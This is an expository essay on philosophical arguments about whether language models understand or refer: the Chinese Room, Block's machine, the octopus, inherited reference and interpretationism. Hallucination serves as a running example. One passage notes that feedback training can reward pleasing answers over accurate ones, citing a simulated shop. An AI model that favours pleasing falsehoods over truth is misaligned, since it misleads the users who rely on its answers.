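Researchers would first look for an internal state that distinguishes well-supported answers from unsupported ones. They would check that it does so for negated and reworded statements, and across topics such as birthdays, chemistry and case law. They would then change the state and see whether the model switched between answering and abstaining. If the state passed these tests, they could examine it during ordinary hallucinations without changing it.

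When a model gives a wrong birthday, its internal state might indicate that the date was well supported. The model would then have misrepresented how much support it had, and the error would be close to a false belief. If the state indicated that the date had no support, the model would have asserted it anyway, as Frankfurt's bullshitter would. If researchers looked hard and found no state that distinguished the wrong date from dates the model gets right, the answer would be more like a random draw, and we could criticize it only by the standards we apply to instruments and documents. The result might well differ between questions.

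Kalai and colleagues' proposal for grading offers a second test, which works even without access to a model's internal states. Researchers could ask the same questions several times while raising the stated penalty for errors, so that the confidence needed to justify answering rose from zero to 50%, 75% and 90%. A model with a usable sign of its own ignorance would withhold mostly wrong answers as the penalty rose, while one that merely reacted to the mention of a penalty would withhold right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

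## The case that language models do not understand

According to several philosophers and linguists, a language model could withhold every wrong answer and still understand nothing it produces. They disagree about what is missing and whether a program could supply it. Searle thinks no computer program could, whatever its data. Others think models lack the right inner workings, or contact with the things words refer to. The disagreement matters for hallucination because future models could be wrong about the world in the way people are if a camera or better training could supply what is missing, but not if no program could.

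### Searle's Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories, such as one in which a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. A reader can infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's programs could draw similar conclusions because they contained "scripts" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story. The philosopher John Searle called this view "strong AI" and argued against it in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980).

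Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to pass back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call his replies answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his replies look like a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. To someone outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

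Searle is doing everything the computer does, so he concludes that the computer doesn't understand Chinese either. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general version that he published in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal. They operate on symbols by their shape (syntax), not their meaning (semantics).
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about a hamburger is about a hamburger.
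3. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. Running a program is therefore never enough to produce a mind.

Searle's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that syntax can't produce meaning, and the Chinese room is his evidence for it. The claim covers every program, so it applies to a language model as much as to Schank's scripts. With enough paper and time, someone who knew no Chinese could do a model's arithmetic by hand and produce fluent Chinese. Searle holds that any meaning in a computer's symbols exists only in the minds of the people who program and use it. On this view, DeepSeek-V3's answer "3 July" was about Adam Kalai only for the people who read it.

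Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He also allows that something made of other materials might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He compares this to asking whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. His original argument doesn't depend on consciousness, although he later described its conclusion in those terms.

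### The systems and robot replies

According to the "systems reply", the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer. The whole system, including the rule book, the notes and the stores of symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize all of this and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle adds that the only reason to think the system understands is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. By that standard, he argues, we would have to say the stomach understands, since we can also describe digestion as information processing.

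Searle's answer assumes that the man must understand whatever a system inside him understands. The philosophers Ned Block and David Cole reply that the result might be more like two people in one head. If someone asked in Chinese how tall the speaker is or what they had for breakfast, the program's answer wouldn't describe the man. If anyone understands the conversation, it is not him, so his ignorance is weak evidence that nothing inside him understands Chinese. Paul and Patricia Churchland similarly point out that a whole brain can understand English even though no single neuron does. These replies don't prove that the system understands Chinese, but they leave Searle's claim about syntax with much less support than he thought it had.

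In the "robot reply", the computer controls a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle points out that this concedes handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines working inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and some of his replies move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that a man inside the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, but argued that other links might work. He admitted that nobody knew which ones would.

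This exchange applies to chatbots that accept pictures. The Nonzero newsletter essay *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models do have semantics. In training, a model develops something like a map with thousands of dimensions, on which "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". A model that can process images can also identify an apple in front of a phone's camera and suggest desserts to make with it. Searle's rule book contains no such map, so the room resembles a language model less than it resembled Schank's programs.

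Searle could still reply that the positions on the map and the images are all just numbers, which the man in the room could look up without learning what an apple is. The essay's argument also depends on its explicit claim that understanding is processing information in broadly the way that brains do when people understand. Anyone who accepts this claim has already rejected Searle's view that no program is enough for understanding.

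Another objection is that a running program isn't purely formal. The philosopher David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. A computer running a program is a physical system, and it can have effects that the written instructions don't. Searle agrees that physical properties matter but denies that the program supplies the right ones. He argues that water pipes could run the same program, and that pipes obviously don't understand Chinese. This argument also relies on intuition, which may be unreliable for such an enormous and unfamiliar system.

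### Block's look-up machine

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a system could behave exactly like an intelligent being and have no intelligence. He imagines a machine built for typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers list every possible conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

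The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the programmer who thought of the pun deserves the credit. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but once we know his method, we no longer take them as evidence of his intelligence.

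Block's argument depends on the premise that intelligence is partly a matter of how a system produces its behaviour, so it concerns the system's internal workings, not its training data, body or consciousness. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* is about intelligence, by which Block means the possession of thought or reason, but one can make the same argument about understanding. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that we can explain the lack of intelligence in Block's machine by its linguistic behaviour, without appealing to its internal processes.

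Nobody could build the machine in practice. Block considers a rough estimate on which there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations would be

$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100}=10^{1500}$$

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the target is a definition of intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly. A single imaginable exception is enough to refute a definition.

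The numbers matter more if someone claims that a language model is such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts just 20 tokens long, and no model could store a reply to each. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorize some passages word for word, but can memorize only so much and also produce text that isn't in their training data. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the general point with a multiplication table. A table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12, so a system that can must be doing something other than looking it up.

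Correct answers to multiplication problems don't show that a language model understands multiplication. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Nikankin and others, who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic handles a narrow pattern in the numbers, and together they give many correct answers without a general method. Millière and Buckner describe a similar but broader scepticism, which holds that models do well on cases that resemble their training examples and can't be relied on elsewhere.

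Block thinks that real intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps including general principles of learning and problem solving, but admits to having little more to say about it. Block also distinguishes the look-up machine from a machine that learns, whose intelligence would be its own even though people had built it. A language model learns, so it isn't Block's look-up machine. It has probably learned general principles in some subjects and a very large collection of narrow tricks in others.

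### Harnad's dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. If someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, every definition leads to more words they don't understand. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols must connect to something outside language, such as what we see and touch.

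The dictionary argument assumes that relations among symbols can't give any of them meaning. It concerns a system's contact with the world, and therefore both its training data and its body. It is less sweeping than Searle's argument because senses and limbs could connect the symbols to the world. Harnad has nevertheless defended the Chinese Room, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2012 that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

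The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this line of thought to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, which van Duijn and colleagues summarize, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to impersonate one of the islanders. This works for small talk, but when the other islander asks for help defending against a bear, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has no experience of what the words refer to.

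The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. A language model learns only from linguistic form, which means the words themselves.
2. The meaning of words depends on their connection to something outside language.
3. Nobody can learn that connection from form alone.

It follows that a language model can't learn meaning, however large it is. The argument is about training data, and it depends mostly on the claim that form alone is not enough to learn meaning.

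The bear example is weak evidence for that claim. The octopus has read only the messages of two people, who may never have mentioned bears. A language model has read many descriptions of bears and how to deal with them, and a current chatbot can give sensible advice. Bender and Koller could reply that giving sensible advice about bears isn't the same as knowing what a bear is. That may be true, but then the octopus's failure to give advice wasn't the real test, and we would need a separate reason to think that text can't supply meaning. People who think words can inherit their reference from other speakers, or get their meaning from relations among concepts, think that it can.

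The premise that models learn only from form is also harder to defend for newer systems. Many process images and sound, and some act as agents, carrying out tasks with other software. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file, then can't open it, and so gets feedback on the word "delete". But they add that this feedback mostly arrives as text in the prompt, and that it changes the model's weights only if developers use it for further training. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether acting as an agent changes how models represent the meanings of words.

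In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that join linguistic forms according to probabilistic patterns, without reference to meaning. This goes further than the octopus argument because it describes how trained models work, not just what a learner could get from text. The claim is true of a model trained only on text if "without reference to meaning" just means that nobody gives the model a list of meanings during training. If the phrase means that nothing inside the trained model corresponds to the meanings of words, the claim needs evidence from the model.

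### Statistical and semantic explanations

According to Millière and Buckner, Titus (2024) argues that sensitivity to the statistical properties of text explains models' behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does. This is also a claim about trained models, and it doesn't rely on the general view that programs can't have meanings, or on models' lack of a body or consciousness.

The main difficulty is that the two explanations may be compatible. The word "bear" often appears near "claws" partly because bears have claws, so a model that responds to the statistical pattern could also be responding indirectly to a fact about bears. Evidence for Titus's view would have to come from cases where familiar wording and meaning favor different answers. The failure of early truth probes on "Penguins cannot fly" suggests how the two can diverge, though only in what a probe detected.

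### The ambiguity barrier

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, offers what it calls a semi-formal proof that word statistics can't determine meaning. It treats a language as a one-to-one match, L, between a set of concepts, K, and a vocabulary, W:

$$L:K\rightarrow W,\qquad L^{-1}:W\rightarrow K$$

A speaker uses the mapping L to turn concepts into words, and a listener uses its inverse to turn words back into concepts. What people mean also affects which words they are likely to use next. Nissani represents these probabilities as a huge table, in which P<sub>ij</sub> is the probability of word i in context j. Human speakers learn the concepts, the words, the mapping between them and the probabilities. A language model receives the vocabulary from its developers and learns only the probabilities.

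Nissani then imagines two communities whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts, such as humans and a species of intelligent, talking ants. They could have the same number of concepts and therefore the same number of words. Their words could also follow one another with the same probabilities. Since the sound or written mark for a concept is arbitrary, the two vocabularies could even look identical.

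Suppose that "dax" follows "blick" four times out of five in both the humans' language and the ants' language. "Blick" and "dax" mean lightning and thunder to the humans, but a scent and a march to the ants. A model trained on either language would learn the same probability, and nothing it learned would indicate whether "dax" meant thunder or a march. Nissani concludes that a language model's words are completely detached from their meanings.

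The argument works only if two worlds with no shared concepts could produce the same statistics. Nissani defends this possibility with the principle that "what exists, is possible", so if one community has a certain set of probabilities, another could have it too. But the fact that humans have these probabilities doesn't show that creatures who share none of our concepts could have them. The small example works because it has only two words and one number. A real language has tens of thousands of words and an immense number of contexts, and the ants would need a counterpart for everything people write about tax law, toothache and the weather.

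If the match were that complete, the two sets of concepts would have exactly the same structure. People who think meaning comes from relations among concepts would then deny that the concepts were wholly different. Nissani assumes these people are wrong about this.

The argument may also rule out meaning in human language. Philosophers have long imagined a brain in a vat that receives from a computer the same nerve signals that an ordinary brain receives from the world. If the mere possibility of a different source were enough to make words meaningless, human words would be meaningless too. Nissani answers that people have learned concepts as well as probabilities. But a brain also has to form its concepts from the signals that reach it, together with whatever it inherits, so we need a reason to think a language model can't form concepts from its own inputs.

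### What the training objective leaves open

Nissani writes that a set of concepts is "evidently missing in any current LLM architecture", on the grounds that developers train models to predict words and don't give them concepts. This argument is close to the redescription fallacy, because a training objective sets what a model has to achieve, not how it does so.

Millière and Buckner note that a model trained only to predict text may also learn to translate or solve mathematical problems. Some researchers call such abilities "emergent". Others find them less mysterious because they can often trace an ability to the training data, as with a model that produces plausible chess moves after training on thousands of games. But we can't tell from the presence of those games in the data whether the model copies moves, follows rough patterns or keeps track of the board.

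The reply defeats arguments that go straight from "it learns by predicting words" to "it only predicts words", but not every argument from how a model learns. Millière and Buckner accept that we can sometimes work out what a model can't do before anyone trains it. Mathematicians have proved limits on what the standard architecture can compute under certain conditions, and a model's data may limit what it can represent.

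The "stochastic parrot" description is weakened the most if its only support is the way models learn. Nissani's claim that models contain no concepts has the same weakness, but the ambiguity argument doesn't need that claim. If the ants' text really had the same statistics as ours, a model would build the same internal structure from either text, however sophisticated that structure was. The argument would still need a better case that such ants could exist.

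The reply that language models do more than predict words doesn't affect Searle's argument, because he denies that even a program simulating every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain would understand Chinese. It doesn't defeat the octopus argument either, because that argument concerns the evidence available to the learner. The human judgements used in post-training may depend on facts about the world, but they reach a language model as scores and more text, which Bender and Koller could still regard as form without meaning.

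Block and Titus make claims about how a system produces its behaviour, so the reply doesn't count against them either. But the fact that a language model predicts the next word doesn't settle whether it resembles Block's machine, or whether statistics explain its answers better than meaning does. Researchers have to study the trained model to find out.

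## The case that language models can grasp meaning from text

In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Anyone who agrees needs to answer two thought experiments, Harnad's dictionary and Bender and Koller's octopus, which suggest that words mean nothing to a learner who has had no contact with what the words refer to.

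There are four main replies. A model's words might inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text. Its internal states might get their meaning from their relations to one another. Training might give those states the function of tracking the world. Or the model might count as having beliefs and intentions because attributing them to it best explains its behaviour.

### Reference inherited from other speakers

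*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses an example to introduce a theory of reference that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. Luke is taking a logic class and has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He has said something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is actually true of Gödel.

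On an older view, a name refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it, so Luke would be talking about Gödel. On Kripke's view, parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and it spreads from speaker to speaker in a chain. Luke refers to Peano because the chain behind his use of the name leads back to Peano, whether or not he knows this.

Putnam made a similar point about words for substances. He imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is not H<sub>2</sub>O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they drink. But their words refer to different liquids, because each community has always used the word for the liquid around it. People also rely on experts, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms.

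Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke's sentence about Peano with the same sentence formed by chance by ants in the sand. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone. Like Luke, a language model has never met Peano, but its training text comes from people whose use of the name goes back to him. They conclude that a model's words could be connected to the world even if, as Bender and Koller argue, the model can't learn what the connection is. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think that depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants don't.

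One reason for doubt is that Kripke required a speaker who picks up a name to intend to refer to the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain of reference. If models have no intentions, they seem unable to continue an existing chain.

Steffen Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), accepts for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and argues that they don't need any to continue a chain of reference. People usually use names automatically, so once they have learned a name, it is enough that they don't intend to change its reference. When they first learn it, something must ensure continuity, and an intention can do this. Koch argues that a language model's design does the same, because developers build models to use words as the training text uses them. He thinks this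 rules out cases like the aardvark called Napoleon. That seems too strong, since a user can ask a chatbot for a story about such an aardvark and get one. But in that case the user has changed the reference, and the model's ordinary uses of the name could still continue the old chain.

Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, drops the requirement for intentions. According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp argues that mechanically repeating a name can pass on its reference, and supports this with cases in which people refer to something involuntarily. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue instead that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it can't plausibly have.

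Accidental copies make it hard to argue that text refers to something only if someone intends every step of its production. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a page from a biography of Shakespeare that falls out of its binding and into a faulty photocopier. The copies still refer to Shakespeare, even though nobody meant to make them. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference, because it depends on what the biographer wrote.

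A language model also produces sentences that nobody has written before, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that picks single words at random from human text. If it produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by luck, each word would have a meaning, but they think the sentence would not. A program that takes an existing sentence and replaces the name could produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. But grammatical structure alone isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but unintelligible. They suggest that a model's new sentences have meaning because the model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. It mostly produces intelligible text, and would very probably have produced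 gibberish if its training text had been gibberish.

On this account, a hallucination can be a meaningful false statement. When DeepSeek-V3 gave "3 July" as Adam Kalai's birthday, its answer was about Kalai, and it was false because he was born on a different date.

### Meaning from relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a concept gets its meaning from its role, which consists of its relations to other concepts. Understanding "prime number", for example, involves knowing how it relates to division and to whole numbers. They deny that meaning has to start with reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although none exist, and they understand "justice" although nobody can point to it. Text contains a great deal of evidence about the relations between concepts, because people use these relations when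 they write.

Conceptual roles depend on how a system's internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill therefore argue that researchers can tell whether a model has meanings only by examining its internal states, not its architecture, training data or training objective.

One difficulty is holism. If the meaning of a concept is its place in a whole network, a change anywhere in the network seems to change every meaning in it. After a model learned last night's football scores, its word "justice" would then mean something slightly different. Holism also makes it hard to say that a model is wrong. If its network differs from ours, its word "Windhoek" might not mean what ours does, so it might not be disagreeing with us about the capital of Namibia. A defender could say that only some relations matter, or that similar meanings are close enough, but would then have to explain which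 relations matter or how similar the meanings must be.

The theory also has trouble with truth conditions, meaning what the world would have to be like for a sentence to be true. "Kalai was born in July" is false because of his date of birth, not because of the relations among "Kalai", "born" and "July". Putnam's two planets raise the same problem. As Mandelkern and Linzen point out, people on both planets draw the same inferences about "water" but refer to different liquids, so inferences alone can't determine reference.

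One response combines the theories, so that meaning depends partly on conceptual role and partly on causal history. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, supports a similar pluralism, on which words can get their meaning in many ways. A combined theory would avoid the problem about water, but it would give up the claim that relations among concepts are enough for meaning.

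It is also unclear whether a language model has the right kind of relations. Millière and Buckner note that Ned Block's original version of the theory included links to perception and behaviour. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise concludes that some interaction with the world is necessary even if meaning comes from inference. For example, people learn to say "this is a cat" when they see one. Millière and Buckner add that statistical correlations may only simulate inferences, because correlations vary only in strength and can't be correct or incorrect the way inferences can.

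### A job acquired in training

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that feedback after pretraining, unlike pretraining, can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer accurate ones, the adjustments to its weights tend to keep or strengthen states that carry such information, because those states help the model answer accurately. Carrying the information becomes the states' function, and a state that leads the model to name the wrong capital has failed to perform it.

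Millière and Buckner conclude from this proposal that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world. A text-only model could do so if it had the right history of feedback, while a model that also processes images might not.

Lederman and Mahowald object that models also produce apparently meaningful text before they receive any human feedback. This is a good objection if the proposal is meant to explain when a model's words refer, since inherited reference can explain that more simply. The objection is weaker if the proposal is about internal states, which might represent nothing even when the words they help produce have meaning.

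Schüle (*On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, 2024) argues that feedback mainly controls a model's output and doesn't change its internal representations much. Schüle cites experiments in which earlier GPT models showed similar semantic abilities before developers used feedback. Mollo and Millière could reply that a state's function depends on why training kept it, not on how much training changed it. But they would need evidence that the feedback favoured the state rather than just leaving it unchanged.

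A more serious problem is that feedback can reward pleasing answers over accurate ones, as it did in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop. The states this training favours might have the function of tracking what users like to hear. If so, a false but pleasing answer wouldn't be a misrepresentation. The proposal works better for training that checks answers against the facts. So even if the proposal is right, feedback doesn't automatically give a model states that are about the world.

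### Beliefs as the best explanation

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. In Lederman and Mahowald's example, a falling apple doesn't meet this test, because gravity explains the fall as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and predicts it more accurately. But a person buying coffee does, because the purchase is much easier to explain by a desire for coffee and a belief about how to get it than by the biology of their cells.

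They argue that models that coin new names may pass this test. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody in the training text had used it for him, so no chain of earlier uses can explain the reference.

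Someone who thinks all the meaning comes from people might look to other sources. One is the raters who gave the model feedback, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without feedback could do the task too. Another is the builders' intentions, as *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues for models' uses of names in general. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams might build the same model for different purposes, only one of them as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only that team's model produced meaningful names. The user's intentions don't seem essential either, because a random process could produce the same prompt by chance. They find the reader's interpretation more promising, but a reader could interpret marks left by the wind in the same way.

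The simplest explanation, they argue, is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation would also predict how it answers further questions about her. They conclude only that anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs and intentions.

The evidence for even this modest conclusion is thin. It consists of one conversation and a proposed experiment in which a model would draw a picture out of text characters and name its parts. The conversation might also be explained without intentions, if the model produces the usual facts about Robespierre but consistently writes a different name. Both explanations predict many of the same answers, so researchers would need cases where they predict different ones.

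Cappelen and Dever defend a much bolder position in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). As Millière and Buckner describe it, they start from the ordinary observation that chatbots answer questions. We are usually good at recognizing when someone has answered a question, and Cappelen and Dever see no reason to distrust this skill when a chatbot replies. They argue that answering requires beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that a chatbot answers questions, we are also justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to it.

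Someone who is sure that chatbots have no beliefs can reverse this argument and conclude that chatbots don't really answer questions. Bender and Inie already deny that chatbots answer questions. Everyday descriptions are also weak evidence about minds because, as Mandelkern and Linzen note, people readily say that a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup.

Block's look-up machine is a problem for any view that relies on behaviour alone. Its conversation would be as consistent with having beliefs as a person's is, but the machine would only be retrieving lines that its programmers had listed. An interpretationist must either accept that the machine has beliefs or add a condition about how a system produces its behaviour.

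Interpretationism is useful for thinking about hallucinations because it lets us judge each answer separately. A model that names Paris as the capital of France, however the user phrases the question, behaves as if it believes this. No single belief about Kalai's birthday would explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. On this view, the model could have many beliefs and still have none about the birthday.

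### Meaningful words and understanding

A parrot can learn to say "the kettle is boiling", and a printed biography contains thousands of true sentences about Shakespeare. The words are meaningful in both cases, but the parrot needn't understand them and the book certainly doesn't. Lederman and Mahowald accept that, on their own theory too, meaningful text doesn't imply understanding. They argue that producing such text requires no understanding, since photocopiers do it, and they are open to the idea that language models have none.

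In the talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp explains the difference with a distinction from the philosopher David Kaplan. In "subjectivist" semantics, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, while in "consumerist" semantics they get it from the language itself, whatever its users believe or intend. Pepp argues that human language has both kinds of meaning, while a model's output has only the consumerist kind, which is real meaning but not a sign of a mind behind the words.

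Inherited reference is therefore not enough for understanding. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so referring to something is very weak evidence of understanding it. The theory is even compatible with much of what Searle says about the Chinese room. The man's replies could refer to hamburgers, because Chinese speakers have long used those symbols for hamburgers, and he still wouldn't understand the replies. Floridi and colleagues similarly argue that language models get around the grounding problem by using text that people have already connected to the world, and that this doesn't amount to understanding.

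Mandelkern and Linzen's last thought experiment shows that isolation needn't prevent reference, but not that a system without thoughts could understand what it writes. In it, Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the outside world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that he can refer to things outside the chamber. But Izzy is a human being, and we naturally assume that he has thoughts and wants to get out.

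The argument from conceptual role is stronger because it concerns what happens inside the system. A book can contain the facts that elms are trees and that trees have roots, but it can't combine them. A system whose internal states combined such facts, including in cases its training text didn't cover, would have some grasp of how the concepts are related, which is a large part of what we mean by understanding a subject. This grasp wouldn't by itself connect the concepts to actual elms, and researchers would still have to show that a particular model had such states.

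The function theory adds a connection to the world that conceptual role lacks. If a state in the model had the job of tracking dates of birth, it would be wrong about a date by a standard that came from the model's own training, whereas a misprinted date in a book is wrong only by the standards of its author and readers. A hallucination could then be a real misrepresentation. That would not amount to understanding, since a frog can misrepresent a bee as a fly without understanding insects. A model would be a stronger candidate for understanding if many such states also supported the right inferences.

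Interpretationism, if true, gives the strongest support for understanding because it attributes beliefs to the model itself, whereas we can explain what a book does without attributing beliefs to it. But having beliefs doesn't guarantee understanding either. Lederman and Mahowald think that rabbits and spiders have beliefs, and Luke sincerely believes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. His logic teacher still wouldn't say he understood the theorem unless he could explain what "incomplete" means or recognize another incomplete system.

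## Criteria for attributing understanding

Teachers set tests like the one Luke would face because pupils often repeat true sentences they don't understand. Philosophers have tried to say what a pupil who passes such a test has that other pupils lack. Most of them had people in mind, and it is often unclear how their answers apply to a machine. For example, a machine might pass the teacher's test by storing answers to far more questions than any pupil could memorize.

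### Seeing how things depend on one another

Understanding even a single event involves connections. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out, to understand why a cup of coffee spilled, we have to connect the spill with something else, such as a knee knocking the table.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of connections a person grasps when they understand something. Some think they are logical relations among the person's beliefs. On this view, you understand why a metal bar rusted if you see that the rusting follows from what you believe about the moisture, the metal and a general law. Others think they are relations in the world, especially the ways in which one thing depends on another. Beliefs are then just one way to grasp these relations, as a map is one way to grasp the layout of Manhattan. The second view makes it easier to attribute understanding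 to machines, because a machine might grasp these relations through something other than beliefs.

Several philosophers have tried to replace the metaphor of "seeing" a connection with abilities. According to *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), James Woodward takes "seeing" a connection to mean being able to answer "What if things had been different?" questions. Someone who understands why coffee spilled when a knee hit the table can say that it would have stayed in the cup if the knee had missed, and that a different tablecloth would have made no difference.

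Alison Hills gives a longer list of criteria. Someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can also work out the conclusion from the reason, and the reason from the conclusion, in similar cases as well as the original one. One objection to the list is that a person without language might still understand things. Language models raise the opposite worry, that they explain things fluently but have none of the other abilities. Similar cases are the best test of this, since a model may have memorized an explanation along with many paraphrases of it.

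Sullivan argues in *Understanding: not know-how* that understanding is not a practical skill like riding a bicycle, although such lists may suggest that it is, because ordinary knowledge of facts already involves the abilities to construct explanations and draw conclusions. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, goes further and argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge. If so, it is harder to attribute understanding to language models, because philosophers usually take knowledge to require belief. Chen and colleagues suggest that, for machines, some other internal representation of the same causes or explanations could replace the belief.

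Logic can make the difference between knowing why and understanding why more exact. A child may know from adults that faulty wiring caused a fire without being able to explain how. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, builds on an earlier logic that separates the two roughly as follows:

$$\exists t\,K_i(t:\varphi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\exists t_1\exists t_2\,K_i\bigl(t_2:(t_1:\varphi)\bigr)$$

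Here φ is the fact that there was a fire, t : φ means that t explains φ, and K<sub>i</sub> means that person i knows what follows. The child satisfies the first formula, with faulty wiring as t. The second formula also requires an explanation of why faulty wiring explains the fire, for example that a current overheated a wire and ignited its insulation. But a child could memorize that too. The formula shows that understanding has more layers than knowledge, but we still need something like Hills's similar cases to tell whether someone has grasped them.

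Daniel Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding is compression is one explanation of why people who understand can deal with new cases. In Wei's summary, someone who understands has a compact representation of the relevant structure, from which they can recover the facts they need, instead of a long list of unconnected facts. Someone who knows that a bus leaves every 12 minutes from six in the morning can work out all 60 departures before six in the evening. The compact version also has to be usable for answering questions about the subject, since a file-compression program can shrink a physics textbook without understanding physics.

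### Accuracy and degrees

Many philosophers hold that understanding must be accurate, or "factive". Someone with a detailed and consistent theory of how the planets influence our moods doesn't understand moods. But good science is full of deliberate falsehoods, such as frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents, which seem to help people understand real slopes and real markets. Defenders of accuracy reply that this understanding comes from the true parts of the theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* considers separately how accurate someone must be to understand why something is so and to understand a whole subject. This seems right, because a historian who gets one date wrong can still understand the French Revolution, but someone who is wrong about what caused a bridge to collapse doesn't understand why it collapsed.

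Understanding also comes in degrees. Wei gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round it. In a primary school, we would say that the child understands why the Earth orbits the Sun. In a university seminar we might not, because the standard is higher, even though the child understands just as much. A student who does well in the seminar might not satisfy a panel of astrophysicists. In Wei's logic, each standard has a number, so a person can meet the first and fail the third. Ideal understanding means meeting every standard in the series.

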